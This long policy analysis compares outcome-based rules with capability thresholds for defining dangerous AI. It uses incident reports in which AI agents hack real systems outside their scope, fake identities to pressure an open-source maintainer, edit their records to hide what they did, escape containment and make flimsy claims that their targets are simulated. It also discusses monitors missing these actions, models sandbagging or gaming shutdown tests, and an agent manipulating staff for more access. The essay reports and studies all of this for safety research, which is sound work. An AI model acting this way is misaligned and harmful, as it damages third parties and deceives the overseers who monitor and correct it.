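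In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

This activity continued from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved.

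AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5's actions in nine of its 43 runs "impacted real people and organizations". The two statements are compatible because a maintainer who spends an evening dealing with fake accounts is affected but may lose nothing lasting.

According to Anthropic, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

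*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites similar cases at two other companies. Meta's case involved an outside company's test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and a Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Neither Anthropic's summary of the OpenAI case nor these brief references cover how long the intrusions lasted or what was later undone, so some answers below remain open.

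### Four questions about each case

| Case | Had the model crossed a capability threshold? | Was control lost? | Did it resist shutdown? | Was any effect irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic has none for hacking | Only by broad definitions | Nobody tried to stop it | Possibly: copied records, a deleted account |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Anthropic has none for hacking | Only by broad definitions | Nobody tried to stop it | None known |
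| Internal research model | Anthropic has none for hacking | Only by broad definitions | Nobody tried to stop it, and it stopped by itself | None known |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has none for hacking | Only by broad definitions | No, it tried to stop and could not | Possibly: it read personal information |
| AISI's test | None for hacking at Anthropic; OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol no higher than High | Only by broad definitions | No sign of it when staff ended the runs | None known |
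| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical | Yes by broad definitions, since the models escaped containment | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta and Google | Unclear | Yes by broad definitions | Unclear | Unclear |

The first column helps little here because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for breaking into other people's computers. A model may have crossed the threshold for known biological weapons, but that has no bearing on a break-in. The sabotage threshold is more relevant, but it depends on access to sensitive assets, and Anthropic ran these tests on machines that could not reach its sensitive internal systems.

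Whether people lost control depends almost entirely on the definition. Every case meets the Hawley–Blumenthal wording, which includes any system that operates beyond its intended scope. They arguably also meet the EU's wording, which covers losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and in the Anthropic and AISI cases the sessions ended on their own or staff ended them. On Stix and colleagues' scale, these cases look like Deviations, since nothing suggests losses anywhere near $1.4 billion.

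There is very little evidence about shutdown. Nobody tried to stop the models in the Anthropic incidents, so the lack of resistance does not show that they would have complied. In the Opus 4.6 test, the people running it had not given the model a working way to stop. A rule based only on resistance would have missed that problem, even though a system that is unable to stop may do as much damage as one that refuses.

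AISI's case also shows that ending one run may not stop an attack. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so the attack could continue even if each agent obeyed every order to stop.

The last column depends on which state people want to restore. Opus 4.7 permanently ended the state in which no outsider had ever seen the company's records. If people instead want a state in which nobody can misuse the records, Anthropic could perhaps restore it by deleting its copies while the company changed its passwords. Even that is uncertain, because the model found signs that other intruders had already broken in, and Anthropic suspects they were also AI agents.

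### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the people and systems it attacked were simulated. If that had been an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this by replaying the attack on the open-source project.

An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not hurt anyone.

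The attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 prepared or attempted an attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

The researchers also paused the model and asked it about the situation. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. Given the same information, it still attacked. Asking Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have produced a reassuring answer but revealed very little about what it would do.

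The model also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers now use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on.

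Anthropic got a more encouraging result from its own incident. When researchers inserted a line stating clearly that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original way of publishing the package. In 22% of these replays, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Weaker evidence had barely changed its actions.

The position of the added text may explain part of the difference. Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. AISI's additions were inside a long summary. So an operator who gives a clear warning at the start of a ten-hour task can't assume it will still work at the end.

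A model's belief that it has permission sometimes affects its behaviour more than its belief that the target is real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but usually answered that it had authority. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference, but adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which it accessed the company's system from about 69% to 23%. Most of the remaining access was only reading. A model's stated views can therefore help predict its behaviour, but investigators have to change those views and watch what the model does to learn which ones matter.

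In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, largely because the models had written that everything was simulated. In September, it withdrew that view and said it should not have inferred what the models believed from their statements alone.

Stated views can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, another AI model that reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results. But removing the reasoning is not always better, since the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it had caused.

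An important weakness of the replays is that they were simulations, so a model that treated its target as fake was right. Järviniemi and colleagues found relatively little of this reasoning in most models, though GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs in a wider test that the results it was seeing were fabricated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. That seems sensible, since the models in these incidents wrote the same while attacking real people.

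### An irreversible act without irreversible harm

In late October 2026, the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Nobody broke into anything or disobeyed an instruction, but the release is more clearly irreversible than anything in the table because Mistral cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

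Mistral's release is irreversible, but it causes harm only if somebody loses something. If people use their copies to translate letters and write software, the release may never cause serious harm. If someone uses a copy to attack a hospital, whether that harm is permanent depends on whether the hospital has backups and whether patients die. Mistral has certainly lost a remedy, because it can't withdraw the model or add a filter to every copy if users discover a dangerous ability next year.

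Opus 4.7's deletion of a user account was harmful from the start, but the company might have been able to undo it in a few minutes if it had a backup.

A rule triggered by irreversible acts would therefore cover Mistral's release but might not cover the deletion. It would also cover publishing the weights of a simple spelling corrector, so it would need a second condition about how dangerous the model is. A rule triggered by irreversible harm would cover the release only if such harm had already happened or somebody judged it likely enough. Under a capability threshold, the classification would depend on what Large 4 can do, whether or not Mistral had released the weights.

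### Where the criteria agree and disagree

On a strict reading, neither criterion would have classified the Anthropic or AISI cases as dangerous. The models in the Anthropic cases had not crossed a relevant threshold, nobody permanently lost control, and no one has shown that any serious harm was irreversible. But both criteria missed something that the people responsible thought was important. AISI declared a security incident, and Anthropic called its own cases serious and later raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

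A prospective-outcome rule could have identified the danger only if somebody had judged the risk correctly beforehand. AISI had weighed the risk of giving models internet access and accepted it for earlier generations, but it says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

The approaches differ most on access. The Claude models in these incidents ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released products. When Anthropic applied those filters to the records of the first three incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, and one flag is enough to end a session. An outcome criterion would treat the unfiltered test with an open connection as much more dangerous than the released product, while a capability threshold would treat them alike.

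They can also rank models differently. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
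| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is newer than Mythos 5 but tried far less often, so ability alone does not determine behaviour. However, the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Astra's result is a useful check on OpenAI's own test, in which the model never attacked the surrounding security systems. It shows that a model can behave perfectly in one test and badly in another.

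Some evidence here also favours capability thresholds. Among the OpenAI models, the rate rose with each generation. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, and seldom the harm they might do. Models like these may attack more often as they get better at overcoming such obstacles.

### How far to trust a handful of cases

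These cases show only that such behaviour is possible, not how common it is. Anthropic's first search of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection, and some of its prompts wrongly led the model to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Neither figure is an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use, such as helping someone with a spreadsheet.

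Results from controlled tests differ almost as much. In Anthropic's simulation of a hacking challenge, Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 33% of runs, about a hundred times the 0.3% in AISI's test. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and had another AI model try to provoke bad behaviour. Both tests found much higher rates for Mythos 5 than for the newer Claude models, so they are more useful for comparing these models than for setting an acceptable rate.

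The accounts have changed. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped after recognising a real target. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. In its September account, Anthropic first wrote that this model had entered several outside systems, then corrected the number to one.

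Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosures are partly marketing, and points out that neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic intrusions would have happened without prompting. The point about prompting is fair, since people had told these models to hack something. Marketing is a weaker explanation for AISI's report, which describes a government institute's own mistakes. METR and Redwood Research have investigated the OpenAI case independently, and Anthropic has given METR wide access to its records and staff.

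A larger problem is that other cases may have gone undetected. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity, which is strong evidence about its own tests. But most organisations keep no such records of what AI agents do to them. Two of the companies whose systems Claude models entered learned about it only because Anthropic told them.

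## Does a rule defined by outcomes act too late, and which rule is easier to game?

Anthropic's models had finished breaking into other companies' systems long before anyone noticed. Investigators could still learn from these cases and help repair the damage, which nobody could do after human extinction.

Some campaigners want governments to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez (2025), a lawyer with experience in technology companies, argues in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* that such a ban would fail because a rule defined only by extinction cannot apply until it is too late to enforce.

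Hernandez would model AI rules on arms control, which regulates the precursors of a disaster. International inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, so they try to detect when that much goes missing. Other agreements cover nuclear tests of any size and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, the precursors might be the ability to replicate without help, gather resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically, though Hernandez offers these only as illustrations.

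The objection defeats any rule that applies only after a harm has happened, if that harm would leave nobody able to respond. But the campaigners' definition contains the word "could", so it also covers harms that haven't happened yet, and a regulator could apply it before anyone is hurt.

### Laws that apply before anyone is hurt

Many laws already judge conduct by the harm it could have caused. In England, someone who drives past a school at 90 miles an hour commits the offence of dangerous driving even if they hit nobody. The court decides whether the danger would have been obvious to a careful driver. English law also sets a blood-alcohol limit of 80 mg per 100 ml, which works more like a capability threshold because a driver above it is guilty even if they drove perfectly.

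Hernandez's own examples from European and American law only partly support the case for precise precursors. European data protection law acts early, since regulators can fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has stolen any data, but "inadequate" is a judgement about risk, with no exact line. American export controls have a fairly clear line, since a company commits an offence by supplying restricted software without a licence. European product liability law is strict, in that it does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless, but it acts late, compensating people only after a defective product has injured them or damaged something.

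The comparison with driving has two weaknesses. Courts can recognise dangerous driving because they have seen thousands of crashes, but nobody has seen an AI system cause a global catastrophe. The police also usually catch dangerous drivers after they have started driving, which is tolerable because most dangerous journeys kill nobody and punishing some drivers deters others. A ban on risking extinction has to prevent the first disaster, so somebody would need the power to refuse permission before a company builds or releases an AI system.

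Prospective-outcome rules can therefore act in time in principle, but only if the regulator can act on uncertain evidence. Capability thresholds can also act too late, because testers usually need a trained model. OpenAI had already built much of Astra when it found that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and somebody could have stolen the model by then.

### Can a ban have a fuzzy definition?

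In the blog post *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT (2024) defends imprecise bans by pointing out that courts often decide questions that nobody can measure. Whether a killing is murder, for example, depends on what the killer intended and believed. Governments can also act against a plan long before it succeeds. If a company hired nuclear engineers with the stated goal of blowing up a city, the authorities would presumably shut it down even if its staff had only done calculations on a whiteboard.

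TsviBT, who says they know little about policy, adds that a ban could slow research even if some people evaded it, because most researchers want to publish their work and feel that society approves of it.

Hernandez replies that society can tolerate a court that confuses murder with manslaughter, but not one that wrongly allows a system that causes extinction. Murderers also go to prison, while a company that broke an AI ban would probably pay a fine and could treat it as a business expense. Hernandez compares this to multinational companies avoiding tax by following the wording of the law while defeating its purpose, and guesses that they get away with "maybe 80%" of what the law was meant to prevent.

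The point about fines is a good argument for heavier penalties under either kind of rule. The point about errors is a less convincing argument for precision, because a precise line in the wrong place could also let through a catastrophic system. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but as one reader of Hernandez's post commented, nobody knows the equivalent for AGI.

Another reader suggested starting with a definition that is too broad and narrowing it as people learn more. This would reduce the chance of missing a dangerous system, but it would also ban many harmless ones at first. Hernandez agrees that governments should not wait for a perfect definition.

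### Ten incidents and an escalation framework

Incident-reporting rules offer some evidence about how outcome criteria work in practice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They worked through ten documented incidents, asking what people would have known at each stage and whether that would have been enough to raise the alarm. They found that five incidents qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert, and discarded the other three.

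They conclude that a rule that waits for confirmed harm will often take effect too late to prevent it. A developer may see its model help a user with a biological weapon, but cannot see what the user does next. The police or a hospital may eventually see the harm, but they know nothing about the conversation. The developer learns of the danger first but has the least incentive to report it.

Gomez and colleagues therefore escalate three kinds of event immediately, even if no one has been harmed: help with weapons of mass destruction, the escape or theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules oblige countries to report even a single case of smallpox. This offers a practical reply to Hernandez, because governments can choose an outcome they want to prevent and require action at an early, observable event.

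But an early trigger should not depend on intent. The smallpox rule, for example, applies whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Gomez and colleagues considered intent as a criterion and rejected it, partly because people can rarely establish it when an incident has just begun. In a murder trial, establishing intent can take months.

Requiring proof that AI was involved can also cause delay. One of the discarded incidents was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. It failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI had helped the suspects.

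Judging incidents one at a time misses harm that accumulates. Thousands of people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might score 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale, too low for escalation. When they counted the images as one incident with a common cause, that incident qualified for escalation. EU rules similarly require financial companies to count together computer failures that share a cause.

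Their scoring of this case is not entirely consistent, which suggests that people applying the same criteria could easily disagree. They report that the images together passed the severity test, which requires a score of at least 4, but that the case never scored above 3 in any one category of harm.

Some harms are continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alarm triggered by that figure would never stop. They suggest watching for an abnormal increase, as banks do with fraud losses. But this treats the existing level of harm as normal, and a company that set its own baseline could set it high.

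Legal wording can also be impractical. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. To apply it, a developer would have to list the relevant laws, decide what breaks each one and work out how a breach would appear in its data. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion are much easier to understand, but a break-in that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both.

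The study is useful for finding flaws, but it does not measure how often they matter. Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on ten incidents they had chosen, nearly all of them serious, so the results show little about how many false alarms the framework would produce.

### How developers could game each criterion

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. It applies both to rules based on irreversible effects and to rules based on capability thresholds.

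Suppose a law requires expensive safeguards for any model that solves at least 60% of a set of virology problems. The developer gives its model one attempt at each problem and no access to scientific papers, and the model scores 55%. Customers then give it access to papers and ten attempts at each problem, and it solves 75%. The test may have been a fair guide to the model's ability before the law gave the developer a strong financial reason to keep the score low.

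Now suppose the law instead forbids release if the chance of a permanent catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000 a year. The company's analysts estimate it at 4 in 10,000, by multiplying three numbers: the chance that the model starts something catastrophic, the chance that monitoring misses it and the chance that nobody can undo it. Managers ask the analysts to look again, and they reduce each number by 40%:

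4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.86

The estimate is now below the limit. None of the changes looks outrageous, and nobody can prove that any of them is wrong.

Developers have other ways to game each criterion, and some are easier to expose than others:

| Criterion | How a developer could game it | How an outsider could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Test with few attempts or poor tools | Repeat the test with more attempts and better tools |
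| Capability threshold | Test a narrow set of skills | Use new problems that the developer has not seen |
| Capability threshold | Keep each release just under the line | Require safeguards some distance below it |
| Outcome criterion | Make optimistic estimates of risk | Get independent estimates |
| Outcome criterion | Define harm narrowly, for instance as physical damage only | Define harm in the law |
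| Outcome criterion | Avoid looking for incidents | Require records and regular searches |
| Outcome criterion | Train the model to pass shutdown tests | Test it in unfamiliar, realistic settings |

Not looking for incidents may be the easiest of these methods. Anthropic found four break-ins by searching its old records. A company that kept no records would have found none, and would have appeared safer under a badly designed rule.

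Developers can also defeat a shutdown test without meaning to. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 5% of tests and engineers retrain it until the figure is zero. They may have taught it to stop whenever people ask, or to stop only in situations that resemble the tests. The score would be the same either way, so the engineers would need a different kind of test to find out which they had done. If they trained on that test too, they would have the same problem.

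Outcome criteria are probably easier to game than capability thresholds while companies assess themselves. An outsider with access to a model can repeat a virology test and compare the scores, but nobody can repeat an estimate of the chance of catastrophe that way. However, a company can defeat the purpose of capability thresholds without any dishonesty, by legally building a model with a dangerous ability that the list leaves out.

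Models could game both criteria too, by deliberately underperforming on a capability test or behaving well in a shutdown test, and fines and prison sentences do not deter them. Testers can sometimes reveal a hidden ability by training the model further on the task. In a shutdown test, however, further training may remove the bad behaviour they are looking for or teach the model to conceal it. A model may also hide an effect that has already occurred, as Mythos 5 did when it edited its earlier activity on the open-source project. A regulator who relies on reports of harm therefore needs records that the model cannot change.

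### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers would call the blood-alcohol limit a rule and the ban on dangerous driving a standard. A rule is quick to apply, and people can know in advance what is legal. But the blood-alcohol limit punishes someone slightly over it who drives well, and it does not cover an exhausted driver who has drunk nothing. The standard can cover the exhausted driver, but a court has to hear evidence first, and people may not know exactly what is forbidden until the court decides.

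Definitions of dangerous AI based on outcomes and those based on capabilities can both be written as either precise rules or broad standards. California's limit of $1 billion in property damage is a precise rule about an outcome, while Anthropic's threshold for models that "significantly" help people to make weapons is a broad standard about a capability. An argument for precision is therefore not necessarily an argument for capability thresholds.

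A precise rule works badly if it measures the wrong thing. Readers of Hernandez's post discussed the former US ban on assault weapons, which listed particular models and features. Hernandez thought the list, whatever its flaws, gave the ban a clear legal meaning. One reader argued that much of the list concerned whether a gun looked military, and that the ban left some hunting rifles legal even though they were more powerful. The limit on magazine size made more sense, because a gunman who has to reload gives people a chance to stop him.

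A reader who works in Tokyo described an alternative, saying that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its lines vague and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. The reader added that the authority's published answers to companies' questions do not protect a company that exploits a loophole in bad faith. An AI regulator could work the same way. The reader acknowledged that officials with this much discretion could become corrupt, but trusted the authority's professionalism to prevent it.

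Hernandez doubted that this would work in Europe and worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The reader replied that any worldwide ban would need a way to catch such moves. That is true, but catching them would be especially hard if each country interpreted a broad standard differently. The Tokyo example is one person's experience of tax law, so it is evidence only that a vague standard can sometimes work.

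### The dispute over limiting perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about perplexity, a very precise measure. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use it to compare their models and to help set shared limits on them.

Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, the measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If q is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next,

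log-perplexity = average of −log q

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. A lower number means better prediction, so developers would agree not to go below a certain level.

Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable. Developers would wait at the agreed limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as replacing today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He wanted the limits to use "other measurements" as well. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than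 people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit reflects improvements in algorithms. This matters because progress has been fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fixed set of text that it had taken from its own code and kept out of training.

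Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity is a useful research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Developers can change the number by changing how they train or test a model. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The first drawback is clear from OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures, which compare log-perplexity with Anthropic's version of a general index of ability:

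| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI could have made most of its progress in those years without crossing a limit set slightly below GPT-4's level.

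A perplexity limit might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. If other companies' models follow the same pattern, a limit could at most roughly halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and developers under a limit would probably put more effort into improving models in other ways.

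### How easily could developers game perplexity?

A developer under such a limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Because −log 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, but the model could still be extremely capable.

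An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but a developer could use a milder version that made the model assign a probability of e^−100 to the correct token at one position in every thousand. Each such token would add about 100 to the total, raising the average by about 0.1. That would hide more than seven months of progress at the recent rate, and the model would be almost as useful as before.

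*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on how confident each model is. A model that is right more often can score worse if it is far too confident when it is wrong.

Companies can also get different perplexities without cheating, because their models split words into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, for a perplexity of 4. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its perplexity per token is 2, even though both models gave the whole word the same probability. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would restrict Anthropic sooner. OpenAI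 staff replied that this was easy to adjust for, and Ivanov's study adjusted for it.

People who wanted to slow AI development disagreed about how serious a problem gaming was. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought most plausible alternatives were easier to game. Larsen and colleagues likewise considered a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit at least involves a definite number.

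Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is the stronger objection. Auditors could detect much of the gaming by reading the training code and data, checking which tokens produced the high scores, and training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. But even if no one gamed the perplexity measurement, it would leave out the abilities that separated o3 from GPT-4o.

Developers could also keep discovering better training methods while they waited at the limit. If someone stole those methods, or the companies later lifted the limit, progress could suddenly catch up. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worth having, because it would give people more time and most ways of slowing AI have a similar problem. They would prefer to combine it with restrictions on new training methods.

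According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a score for the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the numbers. These measures cover more of the danger, but the third depends on an effect that can be hard to attribute to AI, as Anthropic found with its own threshold for automated research.

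Auditors would also have to decide what counts as gaming. If a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, their perplexity may get worse even though the company made the change for good engineering reasons. Larsen and colleagues think such cases could be unclear. An agreement based on an exact number would therefore still need a broader standard against evasion, and someone independent to apply it.

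## Can outcome criteria and capability thresholds be combined in one rule?

A rule can define the danger by an outcome and use something easier to check to decide when safeguards apply. Four designs do this, using a model's skill, its access, its record of incidents, or whether people could undo its actions.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a limit on harm

Because direct estimates of risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use the limit on harm to choose the capability threshold, in three steps:

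1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model that traces the routes from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

After that, testers only have to measure the ability. American nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to judge whether power stations need new requirements.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a government decides that no AI model may add more than 10 expected deaths a year through cyberattacks on hospitals. Analysts estimate that criminals will attempt 200 attacks a year and that 2% would succeed without AI. Each success causes 0.5 deaths on average, because it delays treatment. If the model raises the success rate to s,

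added deaths = 200 × (s − 0.02) × 0.5

This reaches 10 when s is 12%. To find out how skilled a model must be to raise s that high, the analysts ask volunteers to attack a copy of a hospital network using different models.

| Model's score on a hacking test | Attacks that succeed | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2 |
| 40% | 7% | 5 |
| 60% | 12% | 10 |
| 80% | 20% | 18 |

The capability threshold is therefore a score of 60%, or perhaps 50% to leave a buffer. By the same calculation, a model that scores 80% would add 18 deaths, so its safeguards must deny useful help to at least 45% of attackers. OpenAI had no such figure for Astra.

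A derived threshold can also change with conditions outside the model. If hospitals improve their backups and halve the deaths per attack, the acceptable success rate rises to 22%, and even a model that scores 80% is below the threshold. If criminals attempt 400 attacks instead of 200, the threshold falls to a score of 40%.

A government that worried most about permanent harm could set a stricter limit for it. American oil and gas facilities must already meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places like schools and hospitals. The government could also add a lower limit, below which it would treat the risk as acceptable. Britain's nuclear industry treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million. Between that level and the upper limit described earlier, operators must keep reducing the risk unless the cost would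 be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The weak point of a combined rule is the numbers it would need. Between them, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Ziosi and colleagues, and Jackson and colleagues found that companies mostly lack numerical limits on risk, systematic lists of possible misuses and an agreed method of risk modelling. Anterola and colleagues could not estimate the harm from biological weapons.

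A threshold derived today would therefore look more exact than the evidence behind it. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform capability thresholds without determining them. Even a rough derivation is useful, because analysts can do it before a company has a finished model to sell. Once it has one, the company has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

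### Judging the deployment: an agent on a power grid

Because there is no consensus on which capabilities matter for loss of control, Stix and colleagues would instead restrict a system's deployment context (its task and where it performs it), affordances, and permissions, all of which people can already control.

A power grid is a realistic test of this approach. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes AI as increasingly likely to transform how operators run grids, because it can process large amounts of data and search for solutions to complex problems. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than people can protect against the risks.

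Suppose a grid company wants an AI agent to forecast demand and decide which power stations and batteries should meet it. The company might answer the framework's questions as follows:

| Part of the framework | Questions | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Are the stakes high? Could a failure spread to other systems? | Yes to both. An overloaded line can shut down and push its power onto other lines, which then overload too. |
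| Affordances | Does the agent need this access? What else could it do with it? | It needs meter readings and weather forecasts. It does not need the switches that disconnect whole districts. |
| Permissions | What is the least authority that the task requires? | It may adjust batteries slightly by itself. An engineer must approve anything larger. |

The company would also have people try to make the agent fail, and would look for other systems that might make a failure worse. For example, if thousands of car chargers respond automatically to electricity prices, a bad forecast could make them all switch on at the same time.

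The hardest choice is how much the agent may do without approval. Conditions on a grid can change too fast for an engineer to check every response. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how data centres cut their demand on PJM, a large American grid, by 3 gigawatts within seconds. Giving the agent more freedom could help it respond to such events, but would also let it make a larger mistake before anyone noticed.

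Equipment outside the agent should enforce whatever limit the company chooses. OpenAI had trained Operator, its web-browsing agent, to get users' approval before doing anything irreversible, such as buying goods, but it still made the unwanted purchase described earlier. A battery controller that rejects large commands would work even if the agent failed to follow its instructions.

Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate staff into giving them more access. The grid agent could report every week that waiting for approval had wasted money. The reports might be true, and a tired manager might remove the approval step. The company could guard against this by requiring a second person, who does not work with the agent, to agree to any change.

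Over time, the larger problem may be that giving AI systems more access is profitable. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. The cause could be a harmful goal or an ordinary malfunction, so the restrictions would have to last even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular disaster is.

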